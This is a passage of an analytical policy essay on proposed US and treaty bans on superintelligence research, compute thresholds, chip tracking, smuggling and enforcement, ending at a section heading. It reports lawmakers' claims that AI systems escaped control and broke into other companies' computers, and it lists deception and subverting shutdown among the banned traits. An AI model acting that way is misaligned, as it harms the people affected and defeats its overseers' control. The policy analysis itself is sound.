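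The sponsors had earlier proposed an even lower bar. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar from September 3, included systems that match people across a broad range of tasks or that someone could easily modify to do so. Such systems are AGI by most definitions. OpenAI released its Astra model the same day, and its president, Greg Brockman, said the model might be powerful enough to qualify as AGI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). The choice between "match" and "beat" could therefore decide whether the law bans a product already on sale.

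For a small developer, the bill's list of "superintelligence precursor characteristics" matters more than either definition. Del Schlangen, writing in the libertarian magazine Reason, explains that the bill lists six characteristics that "could lead to" superintelligence, including "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development and the ability to get round restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds a system's capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive people, and to modify its own functions. The sponsors' early announcement also named the ability to subvert shutdown commands, which may be the sixth.

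The ban would forbid anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of these traits, including for use inside the developer's own company. It would therefore cover investors, as well as laboratories that escape most of California's and Europe's rules because they have no product. Because the traits do not depend on size, the ban could also cover a model that a few people had trained cheaply or downloaded.

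The pause is narrower, covering only systems trained with 10^25 operations or more. It would start at once and end when the new department was fully staffed and had clear rules. After that, a company that built or sold such systems would need a charter from the department. Developers would also have to submit plans before starting work and get approval before releasing anything to the public. Most small developers would fall below the compute threshold and could continue working, provided nothing they made or held had a listed trait.

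Both intentional and reckless violations are crimes punishable by up to 20 years in prison. In American criminal law, a reckless person typically knows of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and goes ahead anyway. A founder who suspected that a model could automate AI research and chose not to test it might therefore be guilty without knowing that it could. This is a sensible way to deal with deliberate ignorance, but it is harsh on someone who tested the model and got an ambiguous result.

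### Whether the bill bans systems that already exist

Schlangen's main objection is that the bill's definition already covers today's models, and that the sponsors have practically admitted it. Their press release introducing the bill stated that today's models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI", both of which are traits the bill lists. Schlangen also cites an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate, mostly because of AI used in the company's research. People could argue over whether a doubling counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but "automate" has no such qualifier.

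A ban on systems that can do AI research may cover few systems if they must do a researcher's whole job. If doing part of the job is enough, the ban would also cover software that automatically searches for good training settings, which has existed for more than a decade. A ban on systems that deceive people could likewise cover a small model that bluffs in a game, as well as many commercial chatbots, which deceive people on occasion despite their developers' efforts. A court might hold some of this wording void for vagueness, but even if it didn't, a careful developer would struggle to get useful legal advice.

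The sponsors may not regard the bill's coverage of existing systems as a mistake. Their summary says the new agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligence, which suggests that they expected some of those capabilities to be in use already. Their case rests largely on recent events. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a press release from Sanders's office, says that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all acknowledged that their AI systems escaped control and broke into other companies' computers. It adds that all three had promised to stop or pause development if their safeguards fell behind, but had taken no meaningful steps to keep that promise. On this view, the bill only turns the companies' own commitments into law.

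That is a strong argument for binding the three companies, which made the promises and had the accidents. It is a weaker argument for a possession offence that covers everyone who has downloaded a capable open model. Casar spoke hopefully of medical breakthroughs and told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI, but that is hard to guarantee when the traits are so broad. One ally, Brendan Steinhauser of the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking the danger seriously but called for "a more measured approach", Roll Call reported.

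### A narrower ban on recursive self-improvement

In November 2026 Casar posted "Ban RSI" (recursive self-improvement). He then told the podcast *Machine Gods* that a "skinny bill" against it would be an important priority in the next Congress and might even win Republican support. The current bill will lapse in January unless Congress passes it, so a shorter one could well replace it.

A skinny bill would drop most of the traits but would still have to define recursive self-improvement, which is the hardest drafting problem. Asked how the ban would work, Casar pointed to the existing Act. Schlangen notes that the Act uses the phrase "recursive self-improvement" only once and doesn't define it. The closest the Act comes to a definition is the trait about automating or accelerating AI research, and "automate" is itself hard to define.

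A legislature could define the forbidden process more precisely. For example, it might forbid a developer to let an AI system design a change to its own training, test the change and build the result into a successor without a person's decision at each stage. An inspector could look for this process in the developer's records. But a company could have one overworked engineer approve everything, and the rule would then do little to slow research. Measuring how much of the work people actually review would tell inspectors more, but it would also take more work.

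The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, a bill from Representatives George Whitesides and Pat Harrigan, would have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation track how well models do AI research on their own, according to *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, from Whitesides's office. Federal evaluators could ask developers for internal figures, including estimates of how much work no human had reviewed. The bill forbids nothing, but officials could later use these figures to write a ban with a numerical limit. However, the figures would come from frontier laboratories that have testing agreements with the government, so they would reveal little about research at a startup without one.

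### Training limits in a draft international agreement

The fullest draft of an international ban starts from the amount of compute used in training, rather than from capability as the Act does. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty that the United States and China would lead. They would have preferred to limit capability directly, but chose compute because nobody can confidently predict what a new model will be able to do before someone trains it.

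The draft would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP, about a third of what DeepSeek used for V3. Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer would need permission. It would have to hand over its training code, give supervised access to its data and estimate the compute. American and Chinese inspectors on site would both have to approve the run in writing. The run could use only methods on an approved list, and the coalition's technical body could order a pause if the model started to show worrying abilities. Below 10^22 FLOP, developers could train without permission.

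Scher and colleagues put the lowest limit at the amount of computation 16 H100s could do in about a week at full speed, or about 18 days at a more realistic 40%. A hobbyist is unlikely to exceed that by accident, but a startup with a modest cloud account could do so in its first month. The draft would also keep clusters of more than 16 H100s in monitored facilities, so that a long run on unmonitored chips would be impractically slow.

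The draft defines a "training run" broadly, to include the fine-tuning of finished models, reinforcement learning, and large automated searches that adjust a model's weights. It sets a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP for further training of existing models. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP and had released the weights of many. Scher and colleagues accept that no one can stop people from using those models, but they think a government could stop large modifications.

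Under the draft agreement, if a developer breaks the training limits without authorisation, the parties presume that it is trying to create superintelligence. Inspectors would not need to find evidence of that intent. The drawback is that the same presumption would apply to a biologist who trained a protein model above the limits without a permit, although the draft lets the technical body grant exceptions for medical technology, self-driving vehicles, safety evaluations and other work that it considers safe.

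### Controlled and prohibited research

Article VIII of the draft restricts research at any scale, partly because steadily improving methods make any fixed threshold less effective over time. Scher and colleagues also worry about sudden jumps. They cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. An approach outside today's deep learning might need so few chips that the training limits would hardly affect it.

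Article VIII covers training methods that would greatly increase the capability of general-purpose systems or greatly reduce the compute required. It also covers ways of training outside monitored facilities, improvements in making AI chips, and the design of faster or more efficient chips. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or climate modelling, stays legal if it does not advance general abilities.

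Under the treaty, an office called the Research Controls division would sort restricted work into two classes. Controlled research could continue, but governments would monitor it and the division could review it. Prohibited research would have to stop. The treaty would also forbid people to help others with prohibited research by funding, hosting, supervising, teaching or publishing it. Because a treaty binds governments, a small firm would be subject to these rules through whatever national law its government passed.

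The draft treaty does not list which topics belong in which class, so a developer could not tell from the text alone whether a new way of choosing training data was controlled or prohibited. The division would instead answer researchers' questions about the boundary, much as the US National Nuclear Security Administration decides which facts about nuclear weapons are secret. This would help honest small firms a great deal if the division replied within days rather than months.

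In an emergency, the head of the technical body could also change the boundary immediately, for up to thirty days without the governing council's approval. This speed is useful in a field where a single paper can matter, but it is a problem for criminal punishment, because a project that was lawful when a firm started it might be prohibited by the end of the week. National laws would need to give firms notice and a short period in which to stop.

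Scher and colleagues find American precedents in the law on nuclear secrets, which can apply to ideas that private citizens develop on their own, and in export controls on cryptography, which held back private use of the technology until 1996. Governments have therefore tried such rules before, but Scher and colleagues warn that this does not establish that they would work for AGI research.

### Whether an auditor could find the line

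Any rule about kinds of research depends on being able to sort experiments into the right class. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes in some detail how this might be done. It proposes slowing AI development by limiting the share of a company's computing that goes into making AI more capable. California's proposed SB 27, which would limit the share of computing used for AI research, would need a method of this kind.

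The company would first log every job on its chips, including the chip-hours it used, who started it, the code and data it used, and which other jobs or AI agents it launched. AI classifiers and human reviewers would then label each job as capabilities work or not. Capabilities work covers experimenting on algorithms and data, producing training data, training stronger models, and any internal use of AI that supports these. The company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, along with descriptions of about 30 projects chosen at random from those it had labelled harmless. An outside auditor would check the result.

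Dean and Larsen admit that they cannot define capabilities work precisely and that many edge cases exist. To deal with this, they count work that makes AI both safer and more capable as capabilities work. They argue that the exact wording matters little as long as a company cannot get large capability gains from computing it has labelled as something else. Even so, they judge the basic method too weak to verify a slowdown, because companies would have strong reasons to cheat. They think auditors could keep the error to about 6% with further measures.

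An error of 6% may be acceptable in a slowdown but would be serious in a ban. If it means 6% of all computing, a company with 100,000 H100s could have 6,000 of them misclassified. At 40% of peak speed, those chips would reach the draft agreement's 10^24 limit in about five days.

A small firm with twelve employees might run only a few dozen substantial jobs in a month, so one competent auditor could read them all without sampling. The 6% would also be a trivial amount of computing. But the method depends on the firm keeping logs and letting the auditor in, and a regulator would have to repeat the audit at hundreds of firms, many of which have never kept such records.

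### A twelve-person firm

A hypothetical company with twelve employees sells a tool for machine-learning engineers. It downloads an open model and trains it further, rewarding it when the code it writes runs correctly and when the experiments it designs give useful results. The company rents 64 H100s for 30 days, which comes to about 6.6 × 10^22 FLOP at 40% of peak speed. It wants to be profitable by next year and has no plans to build AGI.

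| Definition | Result for the firm | What could change the result |
|---|---|---|
| Precursor traits in the Act | Probably forbidden if the tool works well | How a court reads "automate" and "greatly" |
| The Act's 10^25 pause | Probably allowed | Whether the original model's training counts |
| The draft's training limits | Needs permission and monitoring | Another 16 days of tuning, which would pass 10^23 |
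| Article VIII | Unclear until the division rules | Whether the tool, or its tuning method, improves general training |
| A ban based on purpose | Allowed | What the founders told investors |

The company's software writes and tests machine-learning code, so it is meant to accelerate AI research. Under the Act's list of traits, the company may not develop, hold or use the software if it does so greatly. Nobody could be sure on the first day that it would, but the founders might be reckless if they continued after early results looked good. Their investors might also be liable, as might their customers, since they would be deploying the tool. None of them would be liable if the tool turned out to be mediocre.

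Under the compute rule in the same bill, the result is different if only the firm's own training counts, because that training used about 1/150 of 10^25 FLOP. But suppose the firm had started from the largest Llama 3, which Meta trained with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. The finished system would then have been trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, even though the firm had performed well under 1% of that computation. If the law counted the original training, the pause would stop the firm, as well as a student who spent an afternoon adjusting the same model.

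The draft agreement avoids this by setting a separate limit for further training. The firm would pass that limit, 10^22, between the fourth and fifth day, so it would need approval before it began and could use only listed methods. If it went ahead without approval, the authorities would presume it was trying to build superintelligence, even though it makes developer tools.

The outcome is least predictable under Article VIII. The firm would describe its product as an application, like software for drug discovery. A regulator might reply that the distinction between applied and general work disappears when the application is AI research. If a customer's copy of the tool discovered a training method that halved the necessary compute, the discovery could count as restricted research even though no person had set out to do any. Dean and Larsen's scheme would settle the matter quickly, because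 all the firm's tuning plainly makes a model more capable and would therefore count as capabilities work.

A purpose test can be stricter than it looks. Founders who need money have a strong incentive to promise investors an AI that builds AI, and a prosecutor could use that promise as evidence of purpose. A rival firm with the same code but a more modest pitch would not face this risk.

### Complying in form while continuing in substance

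The lawyer's post on LessWrong compares the likely response to an AGI ban with tax avoidance, in which multinational companies obey the letter of the law and still achieve most of what it was meant to prevent. Small firms usually can't afford such planning, but if the definition were loose, even a small firm could reorganise fairly cheaply and continue much as before.

Tuning is the most obvious example. A law that counts only the first stage of training would not cover the twelve-person firm, no matter how good its tool became. Counting all the compute in a model's history would outlaw trivial changes to large open models. The draft's separate limit for later training is a better compromise, but it applies to each run, so a national law would also have to add up successive runs on the same model.

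Some firms may not train any models. They could rent access to another company's model, write software that sets many copies to work on research problems, and sell the results. The draft's training limits would not cover such a firm, because its definition of the methods used to create frontier models leaves out techniques such as prompting, which do not change a model's weights. The Act's traits might cover it, because they apply to what the whole system can do. In the accounts that Dean and Larsen propose, the firm's work would appear on its supplier's books as "serving customers". A research rule therefore has to forbid using AI to carry out prohibited research, whoever owns the model and whether or not anyone trains it.

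If the law applies only to whoever runs an experiment, a company can pay a contractor to run it, or fund a separate firm and buy the results. The Act's ban on funding would help prevent this, as would Article VIII's ban on funding, hosting and supervising. A statute should go further and treat commissioned work as the work of both parties. Dean and Larsen note that a company's use of outside computing could make its figures misleading even without deliberate deception, so the company should have to disclose its contractors' chips as well as its own. Investors need some protection in return, perhaps a defence for those who asked to see the firm's approvals and received convincing forgeries.

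Publication is harder to restrict, partly because speech has constitutional protection. But if a firm can lawfully publish a much cheaper training method, someone in a country without a ban can use it to train the model instead. Article VIII forbids publishing prohibited research. A legislature that thought this excessive could ban only working code and detailed instructions for prohibited methods, leaving scientists free to discuss the general ideas, though this would not remove all of the danger.

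A sensible ban would permit safety research, but this research often looks exactly like the kind the ban forbids. For example, a test of how well a model does AI research can also be used as a target for training it to do that research better. If firms could claim an exemption just by calling their work safety research, many would apply the label to other work. It would be safer to approve named projects, with a limit on compute and conditions on who receives the results. Approval has to be quick and cheap because small nonprofits do some of this work. It also has to cover possession of systems that might be forbidden, because METR and other evaluators cannot find out whether a system has a forbidden trait without running it.

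## Tracking chips, rented computing and data centres

Many policy researchers expect the first sign that someone has broken a ban on AGI research to come from chips, which have serial numbers and need electricity. Advanced chips are also extremely hard to make. Barnett points out that a few factories produce nearly all of them, using fast memory and circuit-printing machines from a handful of suppliers. Officials posted at these sites could count every new chip. Barnett thinks chips that companies have already sold would be much harder to find, and a small developer needs only a few of them.

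### From the factory to the second-hand market

The Taiwanese company TSMC makes Nvidia's H100 chips on silicon wafers. TSMC knows how many wafers Nvidia ordered, and the packaging plant that joins each processor to its memory knows how many working chips came out. Both have duties under American export rules, which presume that an advanced chip falls under the AI-chip controls unless its designer has approval or the factory can show that it doesn't. The Commerce Department narrowed the ways a factory can show this in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The change concerns certain foreign chip designers, so it doesn't affect a startup that buys from Nvidia.

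A server maker such as Dell or Supermicro then mounts the chip in a machine, usually with seven others, and records its serial number for the warranty. The machine goes to the customer directly or through a distributor. Records are fairly good up to this point, because each company in the chain wants to get paid and needs to know which faulty parts it must replace.

If the buyer is in the United States, the seller keeps an invoice, but no federal law requires the seller to report the sale or the buyer to register the machine. Exporters face stricter rules. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), a November 2026 rule, added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to the countries for which exporters of advanced chips need a licence. Buyers with headquarters in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. Exporters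 must also find out who owns and controls their customers.

A cloud company keeps an inventory of the machines it installs and logs which customer used what. But when it replaces its H100s with newer chips and sells the old ones, the only record may be an invoice between two small firms. After a second or third sale, the manufacturer probably doesn't know where the chip is. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require 14 days' notice and official approval before every transfer. A broken chip would count as working until officials had certified its destruction.

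No single authority holds this whole history. Scher and colleagues want governments to collect several years of sales records from chip designers, distributors and server makers, and compare them with the clusters owners have declared. If a university had bought 200 chips and declared 120, an official would ask about the other 80. This should work well for chips that went through ordinary trade, but it would do less to find smuggled chips, which may have no formal records.

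### What each method could notice

Scher and colleagues rated how well eleven ways of finding chips would work on clusters ranging from 100,000 H100-equivalents down to one. Their ratings are informed guesses, because nobody has yet tried a search of this kind. The table combines the ratings with the legal position in December 2026.

| Method | Status | Smallest cluster it could notice |
|---|---|---|
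| Customer checks by cloud companies | Law for overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies; a proposal for most others | One rented chip, since the company bills for it |
| Register of clusters | Proposal | Just over 16 H100-equivalents, if owners are honest or sales records expose them |
| Location checks built into chips | Bill before Congress; the technology is at an early stage | One chip, if it is connected and running the right software |
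| Satellite images | In use | About 10,000 H100-equivalents, sometimes 1,000 |
| Electricity data | Utilities hold it; using it to look for AI clusters is a proposal | About 10,000 |
| On-site inspection | In use for some exported chips; a proposal for AI research | About 100 reliably and 16 sometimes, at an address the inspector already suspects |
| Devices that monitor what chips do | Research and prototypes | Any cluster that has them, though their designers have thousands of chips in mind |

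All the methods that can detect a small cluster require something from its owner or supplier, such as an honest declaration, a customer account or a software update. Satellite imagery can be collected without anyone's cooperation, but it can't be used to detect small clusters.

### Rented computing

Most small developers rent their chips from cloud companies. The twelve-person firm would pay about $92,000 to $138,000 to rent 64 H100s for 30 days, at $2 to $3 per chip-hour. Its cloud company would know who paid, how many chips the firm used and for how long, which is enough to estimate the amount of computation to within a factor of two or so. The cloud company would not normally know whether the firm was training a model, running one or simulating the weather, because customers expect it not to look.

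Under the November rule, overseas data centres need a licence for advanced American chips if they supply "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. They must also check their customers' ownership. The rule does not affect a data centre in Virginia with a customer in California. In January 2024, the Commerce Department had proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers and report those that trained large models. That proposal also left out American customers, whom California's failed SB 1047 would have covered.

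To enforce a research ban, a legislature would have to extend these checks to domestic customers and choose the size of run at which they start. A run of 10^22 FLOP takes about 7,000 H100-hours, or $14,000 to $21,000 at the same rents. A reporting duty at that level would cover many ordinary businesses. A threshold of 10^24 FLOP, or roughly $2 million, would produce far fewer reports but miss most small projects. One office would also have to collect and add up the reports, because a customer who used several providers would look small to each of them.

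I would be tempting to treat renting as a solved problem, since the provider can also simply switch the customer off.

But that depends on the provider being willing to cooperate and subject to the same law. If a firm rents from a small foreign company, the regulator may get no help from the company or its government.

### Registers and location checks

The main American proposal for tracking individual chips is the Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in May 2025. A House committee approved it 42 to 0, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025). Negotiators have now put it in the annual defence bill, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026). The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the bill's text on December 8. Congress has not yet voted on the bill, but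 Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) notes that it has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

The version of the bill that the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) published in June would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported AI chips, so that officials could tell whether someone had diverted them. The bill would also let the department keep a record of each exported chip's location and user, according to PolicyRisk. That record would in effect be a chip register, though only for exported chips.

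The mechanism for verifying a chip's location could be an inspection, a signed statement from the company or an electronic check. For an electronic check, a trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within a thousandth of a second must be within 150 kilometres of the server. This can show that a chip is in Malaysia rather than China, but it can't identify the building or show what the chip is doing.

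The industry disagrees about whether chip tracking is practical. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said that Nvidia's staff had privately told him they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster had nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

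For chips that people already own, Scher and colleagues suggest adding location checks through a software update. Because owners could decline the update, Scher and colleagues would bundle it with security fixes that most people want. They expect a capable government to defeat the checks but think the checks would work better against private groups. The checks could therefore help enforce a ban against small developers who keep their software up to date.

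### Satellites, electricity and inspection

A site with more than 10,000 H100s usually has its own electrical substation and gives off enough heat for a satellite to detect. The chips alone draw more than 7 megawatts, at 700 watts each. A hundred H100s draw 70 kilowatts, about as much as many ordinary commercial buildings use.

Proposals that rely on electricity therefore tend to concern very large sites. One is the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Senator Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate in March 2026. It would halt the construction and upgrading of AI data centres until Congress passed certain protections, and would let the Energy Department issue subpoenas and inspect sites. It covers data centres with a capacity above 20 megawatts if they can also deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single server rack or cool their hardware with liquid. Twenty megawatts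 is enough for about 28,000 H100s alone, or perhaps 13,000 to 16,000 with the rest of the servers and the cooling. The bill also covers any site that develops or runs AI models "at scale", but doesn't define that phrase.

Inspection works at much smaller sizes, because anyone in the room can recognise AI servers. It is harder to be sure that they are the right servers. In August 2025, Supermicro's compliance team counted 2,107 servers at a customer's site in Southeast Asia. American prosecutors allege that these were non-working dummies and that the real ones had already gone to China, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). They also allege that a broker and others swapped serial-number stickers the night before a Commerce Department inspection that December. The broker has pleaded guilty to four counts. Counting servers is evidently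 not enough, and inspectors also need to switch them on and read their serial numbers electronically.

Inspections also need to be unexpected. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the March 2026 version of the bill calls for "periodic" inspections but doesn't require them to be random or at short notice. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the objection is a good one, because an owner who knows the date of an inspection can prepare for it.

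### The limit of 16 H100-equivalents

The draft treaty would allow clusters of up to 16 H100 chips outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues wanted a limit that officials could enforce, but admit that 16 will be challenging to enforce. They consider clusters of 10,000 chips fairly easy to find, are unsure about clusters of 1,000, and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

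The time that a cluster of 16 needs for a training run follows from its speed. An H100 performs up to 989 × 10^12 operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so at 40% of peak:

16 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.4 ≈ 6.3 × 10^15 FLOP a second

At that rate, the cluster takes about 18 days to pass 10^22 FLOP, the threshold above which the draft requires permission. It takes about five years to pass 10^24 FLOP, above which the draft bans training. Scher and colleagues assume faster 8-bit arithmetic and 50% of peak speed, which shortens these times to 7.3 days and two years.

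Few groups would wait five years for a model. If methods improved 3-fold a year, a group that waited two years before starting could get the same result with a ninth of the computation, in under seven months. The limit therefore depends on the treaty's restrictions on research, and its drafters say the limit might have to fall to eight.

The 16 chips alone draw about 11 kilowatts, roughly as much as a fast home charger for an electric car. Nvidia rates its eight-chip H100 server at up to 10.2 kilowatts, so two complete servers could draw about 20, which is as much as a bakery might use. Searching electricity records would therefore turn up a huge number of false leads, and satellite images would show nothing useful. An investigator would have to rely on sales records, undercover purchases and people who report what they have seen.

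The limit could also cover innocent owners. Eight of Nvidia's newer B200 chips, which fit in a single server, are equal to about 18 H100s, so a laboratory could break the rule by buying one machine. The draft separately limits memory to 1,280 gigabytes and counts hardware that people could adapt for AI. A gaming café with 54 computers, each with a 24-gigabyte graphics card, would appear to exceed the memory limit.

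Scher and colleagues would let such owners move their chips to a monitored facility and use them over the internet, much as cloud customers do now, or sell them to the government. The US constitution would probably require the government to compensate owners if it took their chips. Owners would have 120 days to comply, but many would not know that the rule applied to them. The plan is to find clusters of more than 10,000 chips on the first day, those of more than 1,000 by the tenth day and those of more than 100 by the hundredth. Finding clusters of 16 would take until the second year, and single chips would never go on the register.

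### Chips already sold

Nobody has a complete count of the AI chips in private hands. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated around the start of 2026 that the main chip designers had sold more than 15 million H100-equivalents, and the total has grown quickly since. Most are in large data centres. Even if officials accounted for 99.9% of those 15 million, the remaining 15,000 would be enough for more than 900 clusters of 16.

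Estimates of chip smuggling are very uncertain. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that smugglers had probably taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, had earlier estimated between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips for 2024 alone. Nobody seems to have a firm figure for 2026.

Court cases show how some of these chips travelled. EconoTimes describes five American prosecutions involving 14 defendants, in which most of the claims remain allegations. In one, the buyer was a supposed property company that had never completed a property deal. In another, Nvidia's markings were allegedly replaced at a Houston warehouse with those of a brand that doesn't exist. Taiwanese prosecutors allege that 74 of 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips reached China. If each held the usual eight chips, those 74 servers could pass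 10^24 FLOP in about three weeks.

On December 8, 2026, the Justice Department added a third man to the Supermicro case. The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026) reports that he allegedly used his own companies to conceal that the servers were for customers in China and for a company called Megaspeed. *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed* (Oreskovic, 2026) also links Megaspeed to the scheme. One of the first two defendants has pleaded not guilty, and another defendant remains at large.

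These cases are about export, whereas a small American developer can legally buy chips at home from an ordinary dealer. But the cases suggest that paperwork is a weak check when people lie on it. Investigators eventually uncovered the schemes, though often after the chips had left the country. Those operations also involved hundreds or thousands of servers, many companies and a lot of money, so they left much more evidence than someone buying two servers would.

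Few officials do this work. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which polices American exports of all sensitive goods, had a budget of about $190 million in 2025. The Center for a New American Security reported that year that one of the bureau's export control officers covered all of Southeast Asia and Australia. *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) describes four cases that alone involved hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of chips. A domestic register would give such an agency many more owners to check.

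### Checking what known chips are doing

Finding a cluster does not show whether its owner is breaking the law. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check how people use large numbers of chips. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies.

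Under the sensor method, the owner declares every job, and inspectors use the power readings to estimate how much computation the chips did in total. They then rerun a sample of the declared jobs on a separate cluster that both sides trust. If the declared jobs are genuine but add up to only 80% of the total, the owner has to explain the other 20%.

Baker and colleagues think governments could eventually be confident in such checks, and that each layer could work on its own if fully developed. But the technical layers have unsolved problems, and owners could probably get round them today. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of two to five years to develop chip features that would resist secret cheating by a capable government. The layers that rely on people could start much sooner, though nobody knows how well they would work.

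The more important limitation for small developers is that Baker and colleagues chose to consider only the use of thousands of chips for several months, partly to avoid intruding on smaller projects. Their devices could in principle monitor a startup's 64 chips, but it would probably be simpler to require the startup to rent from a monitored data centre. A hidden group would have no devices on its chips, so only the layers that rely on people would be likely to find it.

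### Training across many sites

A limit on the size of each cluster does little if developers can train one model on many small clusters at once. Chips normally exchange so much data during training that companies put them close together. Newer methods let each site train separately for longer between exchanges, so ordinary internet connections are adequate for some models.

In 2024 Prime Intellect, an American company, trained INTELLECT-1 on servers supplied by volunteers and companies on three continents. The project used up to 14 servers at a time, each with eight H100s, to train a model with 10 billion parameters on a trillion tokens. By the usual formula, that took 6 × 10^22 FLOP, six times the level at which the draft treaty would require permission. Yet each server was half the size of the treaty's limit on unmonitored clusters. Later public projects have been larger, but they remain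 far smaller than the leading companies' training runs.

The draft legally treats chips that work together as one cluster, wherever they are. That is sensible, because five separate clusters of 16 H100s could reach 10^24 FLOP in a year if they lost no time to communication. On the same assumption, reaching 10^26 FLOP in a year would take 500 such clusters, or 8,000 chips, which would have cost about $250 million in 2025. A small group could conceivably hide the smaller project, but the larger one would need so many chips, sites and people that somebody would probably notice.

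Barnett lists several possible responses to the problem of enforcement. One is to cap the memory of unmonitored clusters, as the draft does. A common training method needs about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, so a site with 1,280 gigabytes could train a model with at most 80 billion parameters by itself, compared with the 671 billion in DeepSeek's V3. Developers can split a larger model between sites, but the sites then have to exchange much more data.

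Governments could also lower the permitted cluster size, which would make tracking more intrusive, or ask internet providers to look for suspicious patterns of data transfer. Barnett thinks competent adversaries might defeat this monitoring, and suggests that intelligence agencies might have to look for such projects directly. Barnett's own plan would also restrict research on training across many sites. This restriction may be the most useful measure, but some of the methods are already public.

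### What happened to small methamphetamine laboratories

The United States has tried before to stop small, hidden producers by controlling what they need to buy. Methamphetamine can be made from pseudoephedrine, an ingredient in some cold medicines, and in the early 2000s thousands of Americans made it in kitchens and garages. The Combat Methamphetamine Epidemic Act, which took effect in 2006, required shops to keep these medicines behind the counter, check buyers' identity, limit how much each person could buy and record every sale. Many states already had similar rules.

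The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in 2013 that recorded laboratory incidents fell from about 24,000 in 2004 to 7,000 in 2007, then rose to 15,000 in 2010. Producers had learned to make small batches by a simpler method and to recruit many people who each bought a legal amount. Oregon and Mississippi went further by requiring a prescription, and incidents there fell by more than 90% from their peaks.

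The supply of the drug was much less affected. In *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?* (2014), the economists Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg estimated that state restrictions on these medicines cut the number of laboratories by 36%, mainly the smallest, but found no clear change in the drug's price, purity or use. Large producers, many in Mexico, supplied the market instead. When Mexico also restricted pseudoephedrine, they switched to other ingredients.

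An earlier federal operation, in 1995, aimed higher up the supply chain and shut down two companies that supplied much of the raw material for illegal methamphetamine. Dobkin and Nicosia found in 2009 that the drug's price tripled and its purity fell from 90% to 20%, but the price returned to normal within four months and purity had nearly recovered within eighteen.

Chips should in some respects be easier to control than drug ingredients. Pharmacies everywhere sell cold medicine, while an advanced AI chip costs tens of thousands of dollars and comes from one of a few factories. Drug producers found new suppliers within months in 1995, but Barnett notes that new ways of manufacturing chips have historically taken decades to mature. A government that controlled the existing factories would therefore have more power over supply than drug agencies ever had.

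Other differences favour the developer. Drug cooks use up their ingredients and have to keep buying more, whereas a chip works for years, so controls on new sales don't affect chips already in use. Drugs made abroad have to cross a border, where customs officers seize some of them, but a developer abroad can send a finished model over the internet. Closing a third of drug laboratories achieves something even if the rest carry on. A single laboratory that builds AGI could be enough to defeat the ban, because other people can copy what it makes.

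## Finding hidden projects through people and records

Searching for chips is unreliable for projects with fewer than about a hundred H100s, so to find one, an authority would depend mainly on people who knew about it and on the records it left. Scher lists 28 ways to check whether anyone is doing forbidden AI research. Twelve are for declared developers, which the authorities know about and can inspect, and eight are for covert projects. Five others check what known chips are doing, and three are meant to stop capable models and methods from spreading. No country has enforced a ban on AI research, so Scher ranks the 28 using informal judgement and experience in other fields, such as nuclear power and chemical weapons.

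### Declared developers and hidden groups

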